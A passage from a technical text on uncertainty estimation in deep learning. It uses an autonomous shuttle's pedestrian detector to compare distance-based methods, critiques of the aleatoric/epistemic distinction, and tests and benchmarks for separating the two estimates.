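In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) changes the network's output so that it can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or post", without dividing that belief between the individual classes.

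### Distance in feature space

Jürgens and colleagues suspect that evidential scores detect unfamiliar inputs because the scores roughly track how densely the training data fill the network's feature space. Distance-based methods measure this density directly. The features are the numbers, often several hundred, that the network computes just before its final layer. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so each class forms a cluster.

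The simplest method calculates the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features z to the mean μₖ of each class:

dₖ = √[(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)].

The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the features spread in each direction. Suppose a cluster has a standard deviation of 1 along one feature and 4 along another, with no correlation. A point 4 units from the centre has a distance of 4 in the first direction but only 1 in the second, where points that far out are common. The warning score is the distance to the nearest class. Engineers can add this score to a finished detector without retraining it. They usually share one Σ among all classes, because 200 images of a rare class are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 512 features.

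A network can make such distances useless by mapping very different images to the same features, a problem called feature collapse. Training for accuracy encourages this because keeping details that do not help separate the classes does not improve accuracy. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that center loss, a training term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster, worsens the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

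Spectral-normalised Gaussian processes are designed to prevent collapse by limiting how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Many image networks consist of blocks that add a learned change to their input. If the change can stretch distances by at most a factor c < 1, the block multiplies them by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c, so different inputs stay different. This guarantee is weak in deep networks, because with c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

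The method then replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. With a single noise-free example at distance d and a length scale ℓ, the variance as a fraction of its maximum is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), which is 0 at the example, 63% at distance ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. Engineers have to choose ℓ or learn it from data. Practical versions approximate the Gaussian process, because the exact calculation compares the input with every training example.

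Deep deterministic uncertainty constrains the layers in the same way but keeps the softmax output. After training, engineers fit a bell curve to each class's features. A low combined density indicates epistemic uncertainty. Where the density is high, the softmax entropy indicates aleatoric uncertainty. The ambiguous shape in the fog should have a high density and a high entropy, because the training data contain many such images. The carnival costume should have a low density, so its entropy means little. But densities are hard to estimate when there are many features, and Shen and colleagues found that density-based evidential methods may perform poorly even with a moderate number.

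All three methods can miss an input that the network misclassifies if its features resemble those of the training data. The person in the tall grey costume, for example, might produce the features of a bollard. The distance to the "post" cluster is then small, the density is high and the softmax output is confident. The constraint on the layers does not help if the image itself is close to images of bollards. The opposite error also occurs. The first snow of winter may move every image away from the training data, which raises the estimated uncertainty even for images that the detector still classifies correctly.

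Missed pedestrians and consistently wrong labels escape all the methods in the table below, as they escape ensembles.

| Method | What it needs | Cost at run time | What else it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential classification | Training with a special loss; a tuned λ | One pass | An unfamiliar object that produces strong evidence for a wrong class |
| Evidential regression | Measured distances; a tuned λ | One pass with four outputs | Whether noise or slow learning caused a high epistemic estimate |
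| Mahalanobis distance | A trained network; class means and a covariance matrix | One pass and one distance per class | Ambiguity in familiar images; a misread object with familiar features |
| Spectral-normalised Gaussian process | Training with constrained layers; a length scale | One pass and a variance calculation | A misread object with familiar features |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | Training with constrained layers; enough examples of each class | One pass and one density per class | A misread object with familiar features and a confident output |

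## Whether the split is well defined

All the methods for estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty assume that these are two well-defined quantities. Several groups of researchers dispute this assumption, and most of their objections would still hold with more computing power.

### When two opposite models survive

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have 1,024 candidate models for an unfamiliar object. Half give a 100% probability that it is a pedestrian, and half give 0%. New evidence then rules out all but one model from each half. Is the epistemic uncertainty about the object now high or low?

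Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use a case like this in *Position* to show that published definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. If it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, as in the entropy decomposition, it is 1 bit, the maximum. If it is defined as the number of models that still fit the evidence, it is close to zero. Distance-based methods give a third answer, which depends on how many training images resemble this one.

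The first two answers conflict because one concerns which model is right and the other concerns what the object is. Ruling out 1,022 models reduced the uncertainty about the model from 10 bits to 1. It did not reduce the uncertainty about the object, because half of the candidates predicted a pedestrian before and half still do. The planner has to act on what the object is, so disagreement is the more relevant measure.

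Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. Suppose y = x² with no noise, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line is flat, at y = 1/3, and its mean squared error is 0.089 however much data there is. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data cannot reduce it for the chosen class of models, while others, including Haußmann and colleagues, call it epistemic. Many methods define epistemic uncertainty as total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part, so this choice changes both figures.

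Kirchhof and colleagues argue mainly that the distinction fails for chatbots, which can change their own inputs by asking questions. They accept that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still useful for conveying a rough intention and for choosing which examples to label, provided that their users define them. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an earlier version of the argument published in ICLR Blogposts, suggests starting from the source of the uncertainty or from the task. On a hazard worksheet, a source such as "a parked van hides the kerb" points to a remedy more directly than either term does.

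### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy decomposition but question whether its parts measure what their names suggest. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. It should be:

- zero when the learner is sure of the true probability;
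- greatest when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which they treat as complete ignorance;
- larger when the plausible probabilities spread out around the same average;
- unchanged when all the plausible probabilities shift by the same amount.

This table applies the decomposition to five states of knowledge about one object. Where the first column gives two probabilities, they are equally plausible. The last column gives the variance of the plausible probabilities, an alternative measure of epistemic uncertainty.

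| Plausible probabilities of a pedestrian | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Epistemic (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 or 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The entropy decomposition lacks the second property. Its epistemic part, the mutual information, is only 0.28 bits for complete ignorance, as it is for the evidential output (1, 1), but 1 bit for two opposite models. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. The decomposition also lacks the fourth property, because the epistemic part is 0.03 bits in one of the last two rows and 0.11 bits in the other, although the plausible probabilities are 0.2 apart in both.

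Mutual information has the third property, although Wimmer and colleagues say it lacks this one too and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim. Spreading the probabilities around a fixed average leaves the total uncertainty unchanged and always lowers the average entropy, so the epistemic part, which is the difference between them, grows. For example, moving two equally likely values from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8 raises it from 0.03 to 0.28 bits. The counterexample from Wimmer and colleagues compares two states with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test the property.

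*An Isotropic Approach* switches to variance to avoid these problems. Variance does have the fourth property, since it is 0.01 in both of the last two rows. But it is still higher for two opposite models than for complete ignorance.

The properties themselves are open to question, because it is not obvious that equal differences between outputs should count equally. An output of 1 rules out anything but a pedestrian and an output of 0.8 does not, whereas outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 both mean that the object is close to a toss-up. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives a more general reply by deriving the measures from a loss. A logarithmic loss leads to entropy and mutual information, and a squared loss leads to variance. On this view, two measures that give different figures do not contradict each other, because they belong to different losses.

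The derivation also produces a third term, the bias, which measures how far the averaged prediction is from the true probability. When all four ensemble members output 0.01 for an object whose true probability of being a pedestrian is 0.99, the decomposition gives almost no uncertainty, but the bias is 6.5 bits. The detector cannot report the bias because calculating it requires the true probability.

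### Why the parts may not add up

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. Before the detector has seen any foggy images, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum of 1 bit. Subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0 bits, although the true value for these images is 0.88 bits. The difference is therefore at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

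They tested the decomposition on two standard image collections, using ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, and increased each collection's training data from 1% to 100%. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise to a steady value. In three of the four cases it started high and fell, so it partly measured the networks' lack of training. In another test they shrank the images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed, but the ensembles' epistemic estimate stayed low and almost constant.

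In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show that some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also arithmetically impossible in an ensemble with a finite number of members. If five members give an average probability of 1% for "pedestrian", the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, of which at most 0.02 can be epistemic, whatever the individual outputs are. An analyst therefore can't infer the cause of the uncertainty in such confident outputs from finding that it is mostly aleatoric.

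The best defence of the split is to treat the aleatoric and epistemic parts as estimates that depend on what the detector has learned so far. Such estimates can be useful without being accurate, but the engineers cannot report "0.72 bits aleatoric" as a property of the fog.

### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can explain away. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition is incompatible with the standard measure, mutual information. The proof uses a small artificial example that is easy to adapt to the shuttle.

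All the shuttle's training images come from Route A, and the operator now wants to run it on Route B. The crossings on Route B have a blue lamp, which those on Route A lack. In some towns, a lit lamp means that a pedestrian is waiting, and in others it means that the crossing is clear. The engineers consider both conventions equally likely on Route B. The shuttle approaches a lit lamp where a parked van hides the kerb, and it has to predict whether a pedestrian is waiting.

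1. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, because both answers are equally likely.
2. Anyone who knew the convention would know the answer, so the aleatoric part is zero and mutual information assigns the whole bit to the epistemic part.
3. Images from Route A contain no information about the convention. After a million more of them, the epistemic part is still 1 bit.
4. One look at a lit lamp on Route B with the kerb in view reveals the convention and removes the whole bit.

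This uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure. If epistemic uncertainty is instead defined as uncertainty that more training data would reduce, this uncertainty would have to be aleatoric, even though a single observation removes it.

Young's solution is to say which data the engineers could collect. This gives three kinds of uncertainty instead of two:

| Kind | What reduces it | Example for the shuttle |
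|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No data, for a fixed question and fixed inputs | The 30% of foggy shapes that are pedestrians |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | Winter coats that are common on Route A but rare in a small training set |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The blue lamps on Route B |

The boundary between the two epistemic kinds depends partly on how many images one can collect. If a fraction η of the training images shows a lamp with the kerb in view, the average uncertainty remaining after n images is (1 − η)ⁿ bits. With one such image in 100,000, collecting 10,000 images leaves 0.90 bits and collecting 500,000 leaves less than 0.01. Young proves a similar result for noisy observations and concludes that n images barely reduce the uncertainty unless η is at least about 1/n.

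Noise does not change the contrast between the routes. If the lamps are wrong 10% of the time, the epistemic part starts at 0.53 bits. Ten observations on Route B reduce it to less than 0.01 bits on average, while observations on Route A never reduce it.

More data from the old source can increase the epistemic part. When Young raised the number of training examples from 2 to 32 in a simulated regression problem, the epistemic part grew by about 25%. This can happen only if the training data look the same under every hypothesis the engineers are considering, as images from Route A do under both lamp conventions.

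Calibration tests do not reveal the problem either. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every lit lamp is perfectly calibrated across many towns if half of them use each convention. But the true answer never varies within any one town, and the detector has not learned it.

Young considers the objection that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. He answers that this concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data someone could collect. He adds that many systems are built on the stricter definition, whatever their designers say they believe. For example, a data-collection programme might respond to high epistemic uncertainty with more driving on the same route.

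The contradiction does not affect every definition. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and visiting Route B is one such way. Haußmann and colleagues count the uncertainty from a shift to new conditions as epistemic, but note that more data from the original conditions will not remove it. An analyst who uses either definition can still divide uncertainty into two kinds, but has to record where the next data should come from.

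### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Young also proves two results about the disagreement between ensemble members. Each depends on specific assumptions.

The first result shows that disagreement between ensemble members can disappear while epistemic uncertainty remains. It applies to networks that train on many separate problems and then handle a new one, such as a detector that learns from hundreds of towns and then moves to another. It assumes that the network can represent the best possible prediction, that this prediction is unique, and that training reaches it whatever the random seed. If half the towns use one lamp convention and half use the other, the best prediction for a new town is 0.5. Every member learns to output 0.5, so they all agree, but the epistemic uncertainty is still 1 bit.

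Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the problem, where the true value is 0.53 bits. The ensemble's estimate got worse as training continued, falling from 0.33 bits early on to 0.0005 bits at the end (converted from Young's figures, which use natural logarithms).

The second result is closer to an ordinary ensemble, which trains on one dataset. It covers linear models that have more weights than training examples, no noise in the data, and training by gradient descent from random starting weights. Training never changes some combinations of weights, so these keep their random starting values. For a new input x, the variance between members is

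α²‖Px‖²,

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that no training example covers. If the true weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct epistemic variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's figure is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is a hundred times too small. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, Young found that this formula predicted the ensemble's variance with a median error of 1.9%.

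In the linear case, the error factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly and, as with evidential scores, only fixed thresholds become arbitrary. Under the first result, the ensemble loses the ranking too. Young suggests that practical ensembles fall between the two cases, but the proofs do not cover deep detectors trained on a single dataset, so the shuttle's engineers need to test whether the ensemble's disagreement rises on images from a source they kept out of training.

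### One pair of words for several quantities

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the confusion to researchers using two words for more than two quantities. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the average entropy of the current models, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training.

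"The aleatoric uncertainty" of a foggy image could mean any of several quantities, which can have different values. Suppose the image shows a pedestrian 10% of the time on the training route (an entropy of 0.47 bits) and 30% of the time on the test route (0.88 bits). If each ensemble member currently outputs 20%, their average entropy is 0.72 bits. Unlimited training on the training route would bring that average to 0.47 bits, provided that the network can represent the correct proportion.

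Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty in terms of a decision. The analyst specifies the possible actions and the loss from each action in each situation. The uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action, under the probabilities the system currently assigns. This gives the variance when the action is to state a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the action is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic.

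The shuttle's planner must instead decide whether to brake or drive on. Suppose hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000, braking needlessly has a loss of 1, and braking always prevents a collision. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p and braking has an expected loss of 1 − p. The planner should therefore brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1%.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Entropy (bits) | Best action | Expected cost |
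|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | Brake | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Brake | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | Brake | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | Drive on | 0.10 |

The probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 have the same entropy, but their expected costs differ by a factor of almost 100. Braking is almost certainly necessary at 0.99, whereas at 0.01 the planner still has to brake even though braking will nearly always turn out to be unnecessary.

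The reducible part is how much the engineers expect the loss to fall with new data. It depends on the loss function, on how the detector learns, and on the plan for collecting data, so Young's lamps no longer cause a contradiction. The expected loss at a lit lamp is 0.5. Collecting more images on Route A would not reduce it, but visiting Route B would reduce it to zero.

This approach also shows when epistemic uncertainty does not matter to a decision. Suppose the probability of a pedestrian is either 0.2 or 0.6, and both are equally plausible. The entropy decomposition gives an epistemic part of 0.12 bits. But the planner should brake in either case, so data showing which probability is correct would not change its action or reduce the average expected cost of 0.6.

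The main difficulty, as Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge, is agreeing on how much loss to assign to each outcome. If a collision counts as 100 units of loss instead of 1,000, the braking threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. Safety teams often rate severity in broad classes to avoid putting such numbers on injuries. The system's probabilities can also be wrong. If a detector gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.0001, the expected loss from not braking is low and the car drives on, so engineers still need to test the detector against known answers.

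Bickford Smith and colleagues still accept mutual information as an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, but in simple simulations it was often a poor one when the model had seen little data. It was better at estimating how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which may explain why it works well for choosing which examples to label. In their experiments, choosing by mutual information produced more accurate models than choosing by total entropy, although total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty.

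### What survives, and for which uses

Defenders of the distinction mostly accept that it is relative. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that it is "only meaningful and unambiguous within the confines of a model of analysis". Alamri and colleagues cite others who consider the distinction sound and attribute its problems to the current mathematics. The defensible claim is that "reducible" and "irreducible" have definite meanings once the analyst has stated the model, the source of further data and the loss.

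In this form, the distinction can still guide the choice between collecting more data and using better sensors. For aleatory uncertainty, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) recommends redundancy or design margins. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the entropy decomposition remains standard for choosing examples to label, withholding doubtful predictions and detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

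For the shuttle, the record of question, inputs, model class and operating conditions needs two more rows. One states where further data would come from, for example "Route A only until the operator gets permission for Route B". The other states the cost of each type of error, or at least which errors are worse. With these in place, many uses in hazard analysis need no more than the relative claim, and some do not need the split at all:

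| Use | What it requires | Is the relative claim enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a cause and a remedy on the worksheet | A specific change that would reduce the uncertainty | Yes |
| Deciding where to collect data | A comparison of the available sources | Yes |
| Choosing which images to label next | A score that ranks useful images above others | Yes, if tests confirm the ranking |
| Slowing down when uncertainty is high | A tested link between the score and errors | The split is unnecessary |
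| Reacting differently to each kind while driving | Two scores that respond to different causes | No |
| Setting separate numerical limits for each kind | Accurate amounts on a stable scale | No |
| Arguing that the remaining errors are unavoidable | Evidence that no practical sensor, model or data source would help | No |

The worksheet entry for the blue lamps does not need an estimate in bits. "Convention unknown; observe ten crossings on Route B before service starts" states what is unknown and how to find it out, and it remains correct whether a reviewer calls the uncertainty epistemic, mechanism-reducible or something else.

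A planner that slows down for aleatoric uncertainty and calls a remote operator for epistemic uncertainty needs its two scores to distinguish fog from an unfamiliar object on the road. Carefully defining the two kinds of uncertainty cannot guarantee that the scores will do this.

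## Testing whether the two estimates measure different things

An assessor can ask the developer to retrain the component with one cause of uncertainty altered, then see whether the aleatoric or the epistemic estimate changes. The assessor cannot check the estimates directly, because nobody knows the true uncertainty of a camera image.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that each estimate should respond to its own cause of uncertainty and not to the other's. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it a component could pass the test by outputting its total uncertainty twice, under two names. Its "epistemic" figure would rise when data are scarce, and its "aleatoric" figure would rise when labels are noisy.

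### Three tests

| Change to the training data | Epistemic estimate should | Aleatoric estimate should |
|---|---|---|
| Use fewer examples | Rise | Stay the same |
| Add random errors to the labels | Stay nearly the same | Settle at a higher level |
| Withhold a class or condition | Rise for that class or condition | Show no consistent change |

All the retrained copies process the same test images. The shuttle's developer would have to train eight ensembles of five, or 40 networks, to cover four training-set sizes, four noise levels (one of which is the unmodified component) and one withheld class. On a standard set of small photographs, de Jong and colleagues found that using four levels per test instead of ten changed the overall score by no more than about 0.05.

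When they trained ensembles on 1% to 100% of those photographs, the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition rose as accuracy fell (a correlation of 0.96). The aleatoric part should have stayed level, but it fell along with accuracy (a correlation of −0.90). Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it rise, and the length of training may explain the difference. A network that trains on a quarter of the images for the usual number of passes gets a quarter of the usual weight updates. It may then underfit, and the estimator counts the poor fit as noise. The developer should therefore make four times as many passes through a quarter-sized set.

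This test can also mislead if it removes too little data. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so deleting three frames in four leaves the shuttle's detector with nearly the same information. Deleting three drives in four is a fairer test. If accuracy still hardly drops, the training set has to be cut further. Even a clear pass is evidence only about gaps that more of the same data would fill, which excludes the blue lamps on Route B.

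For the label-noise test, the developer flips a known share of the labels at random, so the assessor can predict both the direction and the size of the change in entropy. If 20% of clear pedestrian images are labelled "post", a well-trained detector should give "pedestrian" a probability of 80%, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.72 bits. For the foggy images, 30% of which show a pedestrian, entropy would rise only from 0.88 to 0.96 bits, so the assessor should look mainly at clear images.

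The epistemic estimate may rise slightly in this test without being wrong, because noisy labels carry less information. With 1,000 similar images, the estimate of the 80% rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which shrinks as the number of images grows. Very heavy noise lowers the epistemic estimate instead, because the two parts of the entropy decomposition cannot add up to more than 1 bit in a problem with two classes. An aleatoric part of 0.72 bits therefore leaves at most 0.28 bits for the epistemic part, whatever the detector has learned.

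The result depended heavily on the estimator. For ensembles on the small photographs, the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition had a correlation of 0.31 with the loss of accuracy caused by label noise. When de Jong and colleagues put the noise on the logits instead, as Kendall and Gal do, that correlation was 0.996. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates then rose almost together, so neither could be used to identify the cause.

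To withhold a class, the developer might train the detector without cyclists and then test it on cyclists. De Jong and colleagues withheld each class in turn and measured how often an uncertainty estimate was higher for a random image from the missing class than for a random familiar one. Chance is 50%. The rate was 70% for the ensembles' epistemic estimate and 69% for their aleatoric estimate, although the aleatoric estimate should not have responded consistently to a class the networks had never seen. It probably did so because the networks gave new and familiar images similar features. Passing this test therefore shows that the epistemic estimate can flag the missing class, but not that it does anything the aleatoric estimate doesn't.

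Fog is a bad condition to withhold because it removes information from the image as well as being unfamiliar, so both estimates could rightly rise. Sharp daytime images of cyclists avoid this problem.

The tests also have to use the developer's training recipe. De Jong and colleagues repeated the first two tests with an ensemble pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the small photographs. Each estimate now had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong cause. Many detectors start from a pretrained network, so a good result for networks trained from scratch is weak evidence about those detectors.

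### The ImageNet benchmark

The best-known evidence against the estimates came from checking whether they rank images differently, a simpler test that needs no retraining. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) implemented nineteen uncertainty methods, twelve of which produce a distribution that the entropy decomposition can split. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the two parts on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders.

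Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because networks trained on ImageNet see fewer ambiguous images than clear ones. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated disagreement between human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45.

They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between a Mahalanobis distance, used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and the output of an ordinary classifier, used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The distance was unrelated to annotators' disagreement, as an epistemic score ideally would be. It also detected corrupted images better than the other methods, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same kind and severity. Its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one step stronger.

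De Jong and colleagues object to measuring the correlation between the estimates, because if the true uncertainties are correlated, two perfect estimates must be too. This is a good argument against using a raw correlation, but Mucsányi and colleagues had allowed for it, and 0.78 is well above 0.45. The weak point is the 0.45, which depends on epistemic estimates from the models under test.

In their retraining tests, De Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks on ImageNet from scratch. The epistemic estimate correlated strongly with the size of the training set (0.97) and hardly at all with label noise (0.015). The aleatoric estimate correlated almost perfectly with label noise, but also strongly with the size of the training set (0.95 in absolute value). Only the epistemic estimate therefore passed, although each correlation is based on four training runs.

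### Comparing the estimates with known answers

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built problems in which the true uncertainty is known. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and replaced the answers with the outputs of randomly drawn functions plus known noise. Because they knew how they had drawn the functions, they could calculate which ones remained plausible given the training examples. They varied the type of function, the noise and the coverage of the data to create 312 tasks, and compared 17 methods on them.

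For squared error, their true epistemic uncertainty is

variance of the plausible answers + (prediction − mean of the plausible answers)².

The second term is the bias of the prediction. Suppose the plausible distances to a pedestrian have a mean of 18 m and a variance of 2 m², but the shuttle's detector outputs 21 m. The epistemic uncertainty is 2 + 3² = 11 m². If all the members of an ensemble output about 21 m, the ensemble's estimate of this uncertainty would be close to zero.

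The methods' rank correlations with the truth ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both: SNGP-Het, a spectral-normalised network with a learned noise output, and VLGP, which models the answer and the noise as separate functions. An ordinary Gaussian process was also in the top three for epistemic uncertainty. Evidential regression and NN-DEUP, which learns to predict a network's errors, came last. Most methods tracked the variance term better than the sum of the variance and bias terms, so they missed the bias.

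Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether a withheld condition is a good substitute for known answers. They trained the methods on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimate was higher for red wines. Most red wines are so chemically different from white ones that a simple distance measure identifies them 98% of the time. When the researchers kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the true epistemic variance was still 36% higher for the red ones, because their measurements came in unfamiliar combinations.

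This table shows the results for six methods. In the last two columns, a value of 0.5 is chance level. The correlation between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true epistemic variance was 0.42.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Detection of red wine, all samples | Detection of red wine, matched samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
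| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Laplace | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Evidential regression | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

With all the wines, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as they did against the known answers, but with only the matched wines, this agreement largely disappeared. The ensemble then did best, and VLGP and SNGP-Het were close to chance, even though both tracked the true uncertainty among white wines much better than the ensemble did. The test used a single dataset with only about 134 matched wines of each colour. Still, the result is a reason to withhold at least two conditions from the shuttle's detector: one that changes the whole image, such as snow, and one that combines familiar things in a new way, such as a person pushing a wheelie bin.

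The benchmark covers only numerical predictions from tables of data, so it does not show which method would do best on camera images.

### Training the two estimates on separate targets

The two estimates will probably overlap somewhat if they come from the same set of predictions. Two designs from 2026 give each estimate its own source. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) attach two outputs to a frozen language model. One learns to predict how much annotators disagree (aleatoric), and the other the size of the model's errors (epistemic). Training one output does not change the other's weights.

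On five text datasets, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of this difference came from a training penalty on the correlation itself. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.23 in 24 runs on one of the datasets.

The evidence that each output measures the right thing is weaker. The aleatoric output correlated at 0.42 to 0.74 with the ambiguity of the text, but the epistemic output correlated at only 0.33 to 0.38 with errors. The epistemic output's training target is also questionable. If annotators split 60/40 and the model correctly outputs 0.6, its error is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the label. The epistemic output therefore learns to give a large value where the model has nothing left to learn. As evidence that this uncertainty is reducible, Mukherjee and colleagues report that a training gradient for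 the epistemic output shrank by 6% when they quadrupled the data, but a fall in the estimate itself would be more convincing.

The other design, in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, keeps disagreement between output heads as the epistemic estimate and trains only the aleatoric estimate on annotators' disagreement. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.79 with annotators' disagreement. Removing the aleatoric output left the epistemic estimate's correlation with errors almost unchanged, at about 0.29. This is good evidence that the two estimates are independent, but it also shows that the epistemic estimate is only weakly correlated with errors.

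Both designs work best with several labels per example, so the shuttle's developer would have to pay several annotators to label the same images. Neither paper tested on camera images.

### Why a low correlation is not enough

Low correlation between the two estimates does not show that each measures what it should. Pairing a good aleatoric estimate with the output of a random number generator would produce an excellent score for independence. Mukherjee and colleagues accept this and test the meaning of their outputs separately. In the wine table, the ensemble's two estimates were less correlated than the true uncertainties, yet the ensemble was not among the best methods at recovering either of them.

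A correlation also depends on which cases the analyst includes. Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with separate techniques. For their best model, the rank correlation was 0.91 over all the data but −0.56 in the group labelled as having the highest total uncertainty. They conclude that the model had learned to distinguish the two in difficult cases.

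The way the cases were selected may explain this result instead. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two estimates, so among cases with a high total, a case with a low value for one must have a high value for the other. For example, two unrelated numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a correlation of −0.5 in the quarter of cases with the largest sum. An assessor who wants to examine difficult cases should select them by something other than the estimates, such as distance or weather.

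### What to write if the component fails

De Jong and colleagues conclude that separate estimates are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box". A failure does not make the component's total uncertainty useless, but it limits what the analyst may infer from the split:

| Test result | What the analyst may write |
|---|---|
| The aleatoric estimate changes with the amount of training data | "A high aleatoric estimate does not show that more data would be useless." |
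| The epistemic estimate rises substantially with label noise | "A high epistemic estimate does not show that more data would help." |
| The epistemic estimate does not rise for withheld cyclists | "The component may give no warning of unfamiliar road users." |
| Both estimates respond to every change | "We treat the two figures as one uncertainty score and draw no conclusion about its cause." |
| Both estimates pass all three tests | "On average, the estimates responded to different causes in the conditions we tested." |

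The worksheet can still name a kind of uncertainty after a failure, provided that the evidence doesn't come from the detector's own split. The fog row can keep "aleatoric for this design" because that label is based on the comparison with a thermal sensor and the operator's decision not to buy one. The analyst should delete any sentence that cites the split as support, such as "the estimate was 90% aleatoric, so we collected no more images".

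The last row of the table includes the words "on average" because the tests compare whole datasets. De Jong and colleagues warn that good separation across a dataset may not hold for individual samples, and the shuttle's planner has to react to one object at a time.

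## What the two estimates show in driving: segmentation, depth and detection

The shuttle's planner reacts to objects, but perception networks often output uncertainty for each pixel. Depth estimation networks predict a distance for every pixel, and semantic segmentation networks predict a class for every pixel, such as "road", "pavement" or "person". Object detection networks predict a box, class and position for each object. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty appear in different places in each task, and engineers have to combine the values into something the planner can use.

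### Depth

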